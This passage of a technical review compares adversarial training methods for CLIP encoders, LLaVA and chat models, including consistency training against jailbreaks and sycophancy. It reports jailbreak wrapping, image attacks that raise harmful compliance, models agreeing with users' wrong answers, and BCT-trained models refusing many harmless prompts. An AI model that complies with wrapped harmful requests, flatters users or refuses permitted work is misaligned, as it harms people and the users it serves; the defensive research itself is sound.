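*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes the aim of Mao and colleagues' method as keeping images aligned with text under attack. The loss is PGD adversarial training with fixed text embeddings as the last layer, with no consistency term. They report an average robustness gain of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that Mao and colleagues trained for ten epochs with a two-step attack and a budget of 1/255, and that later work got better results from two epochs with a ten-step attack.

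Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It uses only the names of the ImageNet classes, so training may distort the embeddings of anything else. It also ignores the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, while LLaVA uses the embedding at its full length. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

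$$L_{FARE}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{org}$ is the frozen original encoder. The clean image is within the perturbation budget, so a small FARE loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original. The two encoders are identical at the first update, so the attack needs a random start, as in TRADES.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the clean embedding moves by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_{org}(x)\|$. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 1, the limit is 0.2. The similarities for two classes can shift in opposite directions, so the bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same only if the top class leads by more than 0.4.

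They fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet for two epochs, at about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP. They tested it with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. These are averages over 13 datasets that the fine-tuning did not use:

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
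| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clear advantage is about 7 points of clean accuracy. Its half-point lead at 4/255 in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. Both encoders score 50.0% on PCAM without an attack, and FARE scores 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. On ImageNet, TeCoA is well ahead at 4/255 (44.3% against 33.3%), so labels are worth using when the classes are known in advance.

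FARE makes more difference inside LLaVA, where the new encoder replaced the original and the language model was not retrained. With a training budget of 4/255, the average score on captioning and question answering without an attack was 65.0 for FARE, 55.2 for TeCoA and 76.2 for the original encoder. Under attack at 4/255, the averages fell to 26.3 for FARE, 24.0 for TeCoA and 1.0 for the original.

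Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choosing, using 10,000 APGD steps on 150 combinations of image and target. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with either encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 independent trials would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 2%. A 500-step attack was much less successful than the 10,000-step one.

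A robust encoder protects only the visual input. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful text requests using its original encoder and 13 using FARE. Images optimised at a budget of 64/255 raised these counts to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

Other methods train on labels and also use a frozen copy of the pretrained model. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which adds a loss term that matches the model's class probabilities to those of the pretrained model. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with FARE, which matches embeddings. PMG-AFT is closer to TRADES than FARE is, but its matching term, like TeCoA's loss, depends on the classes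 used in training.

### Instability at larger budgets

Even with a frozen target, a useless encoder can have a lower FARE loss than the original encoder. Suppose the original embeddings of two images are the numbers 1 and −1, and the budget is large enough for an attacker to turn each image into the other. The original encoder then has a loss of 4 on both images. An encoder that outputs 0 for everything has a loss of 1 on both, although it cannot tell them apart.

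Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, observed a related problem in practice. When they fine-tuned CLIP with the FARE loss, clean accuracy dropped sharply early in training, especially at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. Adding a fixed penalty on the movement of clean embeddings gave a poor trade-off, so they turned the penalty into a constraint:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{org}(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi_{org}(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_{org}(x)\|_2^2$$

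With $\rho = 0.1$, the encoder that outputs 0 breaks the constraint, because its squared distance from the original is 1 and the limit is 0.1.

Training enforces the constraint through a weight $\lambda(x)$ for each image, which a small second network computes from the original embedding. The loss includes $\lambda(x)$ times the amount by which the clean embedding's squared distance from the original exceeds its limit. If the limit is 10, the second network's next update raises the weight when the squared distance is 15 and lowers it when the squared distance is 6. Unlike a fixed beta, this weight adjusts the balance between clean and robust performance during training, but the user still has to choose $\rho$.

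These are averages over the same 13 datasets for a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, under the same two APGD attacks. The original encoder's clean accuracy was 64.0%.

| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust at 4/255 | LORE, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 18.0% | 24.2% |
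| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 17.1% | 22.5% |

Training FARE with a perturbation budget above 4/255 greatly reduces its clean accuracy without improving its robustness at 4/255. LORE loses less clean accuracy, and its advantage over FARE grows with the budget.

LORE's advantage over FARE may not come entirely from the constraint. LORE updates the encoder five times on each batch, and FARE was trained for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate. If FARE made the usual single update per batch, it received only a fifth as many updates. Tests by Khodabandeh and colleagues show that LORE improves with more updates per batch, so a fair comparison would give FARE as many updates as LORE.

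The constraint also guarantees less than it seems to. It limits the change in any cosine similarity to $2\sqrt\rho$, which is 0.63 at $\rho = 0.1$. Cosine similarities range from −1 to 1, so a change this large could reverse almost any prediction. LORE also did not keep clean accuracy high for every model. One ViT-B/32 encoder, trained at 8/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, ended with 28.2%, compared with 17.0% for FARE.

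Khodabandeh and colleagues also ran the gradient-free Square Attack on the models trained at 4/255. The clean accuracies reported with these results match those for ImageNet, although the caption describes an average over 13 datasets. If they are ImageNet results, LORE's accuracy at 4/255 was 33.5% under Square Attack and 17.8% under APGD. APGD, which uses gradients, was much stronger, so there is no sign of gradient masking. The results for a ConvNeXt-B encoder trained with LORE at 8/255 need rechecking, because reported accuracy rises from 38.3% to 47.2% when the attack budget increases from 4/255 to 8/255. A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so the rise must come from a typing error or a failed attack.

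### Perturbing word embeddings

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because an attacker can only replace one word or character with another. A language model, however, first turns each piece of text into a vector, and training can perturb that vector. With $e$ for the embeddings of a text and $f$ for the rest of the model, the loss has the familiar form

$$L(f(e), y) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(f(e)\,\|\,f(e+\delta)\right)$$

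*SMART* (2019) used a smoothness penalty of this kind to fine-tune language models for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It added a second term, based on Bregman proximal point optimisation, that discourages each update from changing the model's outputs too much. This term compares the model with a recent version of itself instead of the frozen copy. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced ALUM, which applied adversarial training during pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and reported better generalisation and robustness for BERT and RoBERTa.

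Both methods were designed mainly to improve benchmark accuracy, as virtual adversarial training had been. Their perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to actual words. A model that is stable within a small region around an embedding may therefore still fail on a reworded sentence, whose embeddings can lie far outside that region.

### Training on plain and wrapped prompts

Chat models face a different kind of perturbation, in which text is added to a prompt. A model may refuse a harmful request when asked directly but comply when the request is placed inside a role-play or other text (a jailbreak). It may also answer a question correctly until the user mentions a preference for a wrong answer, and then agree with the user (sycophancy). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures to respond consistently to a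 plain prompt and the same prompt with such text added.

They compare two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had developed earlier, works on the model's responses:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model answers the plain prompt.
2. Fine-tuning then trains the model for one epoch to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, using ordinary cross-entropy.

This cross-entropy is closely related to the TRADES loss. Averaged over many sampled answers, it equals the KL divergence from the original model's answers on the plain prompt to the new model's answers on the wrapped one, plus a constant. The KL divergence has the same direction as in TRADES, but the target is frozen and training doesn't use an attack to find the worst wrapper.

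Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations instead. With $h_{t,l}$ for the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{org}_{t,l}(\text{plain})\right\|_2^2$$

This resembles FARE applied at every layer. It matches activations only over the text that ends both prompts, because matching them at every position made training go wrong.

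For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The filter also removes cases in which the model gave an unsafe answer to the plain request, because training for consistency with that answer would teach the model to be reliably unsafe.

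The tests used 1,068 wrapped prompts built from ClearHarm, 2,040 from WildguardTest, and 191 harmless prompts that look harmful. Some of the wrappers were new to the model. The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains the model towards the plain-prompt answer, but pushes it away from its bad answer as well.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
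|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stops most of these jailbreaks, but the model also refuses far more of the harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these needless refusals, but they did not test this. The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so the model would refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use.

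The results don't always favour BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, BCT lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%, while training on an older model's answers lowered it to 3.9%. Gemini's XSTest score fell by 8 points after ACT, although Irpan and colleagues describe ACT as having virtually no effect on harmless requests. That test had only 86 prompts, so the fall could be due to chance or a real decline.

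BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy about equally. BCT raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. Gemini already resisted 86.0% of the time, and BCT raised this to 89.2%.

During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the model's answers to the two prompts converged while its internal activations for them moved further apart.

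### Comparing the evidence with that for image classifiers

| | TRADES on images | BCT on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the model's current clean output | the original model's answer to the plain prompt |
| Perturbed input | found by an attack at every update | taken from a prepared set |
| Permitted changes | anything within $\epsilon$ | no formal limit |
| Useless but consistent solution | the same class for every image | a refusal of every request |
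| Usual test | AutoAttack on the finished model | fixed prompts, with seen and unseen wrappers |

The frozen target and the need to measure ordinary behaviour separately from robustness carry over well to language models. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little without the share of harmless requests the model still answers.

Irpan and colleagues don't report testing BCT against an adaptive attacker, who would search for the worst case by studying the fine-tuned model and revising the prompt until something works. Their test is closer to attacking an image classifier with examples made for another network, a method that greatly overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. That result doesn't predict how much worse BCT would do against an adaptive attacker, but it shows why a fixed set of attacks can't establish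 robustness. The tests of FARE are stronger in this respect, because Schlarmann and colleagues optimised new images against each robust encoder.

AutoAttack also counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, whereas the 2.9% is an average over individual wrapped prompts, about 31 of 1,068. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts at one request would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. If the successes all belong to a few requests, most requests would withstand many more attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need fewer.

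The low rate shows that BCT changed the model's response to a wide range of known jailbreaks, including some that were not in its training data, but an effective wrapper may still exist. Without a limit on what counts as a wrapper, the claim that none would work is unclear. The measurement also depends on an automated judge. On deliberately difficult cases, Irpan and colleagues agreed with its verdicts on unsafe answers 91% of the time and on needless refusals 79% of the time.

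A test closer to AutoAttack would optimise prompts against the finished model, with a stated number of attempts per request. It would count the attack on a request as successful if any attempt succeeded, and people would check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
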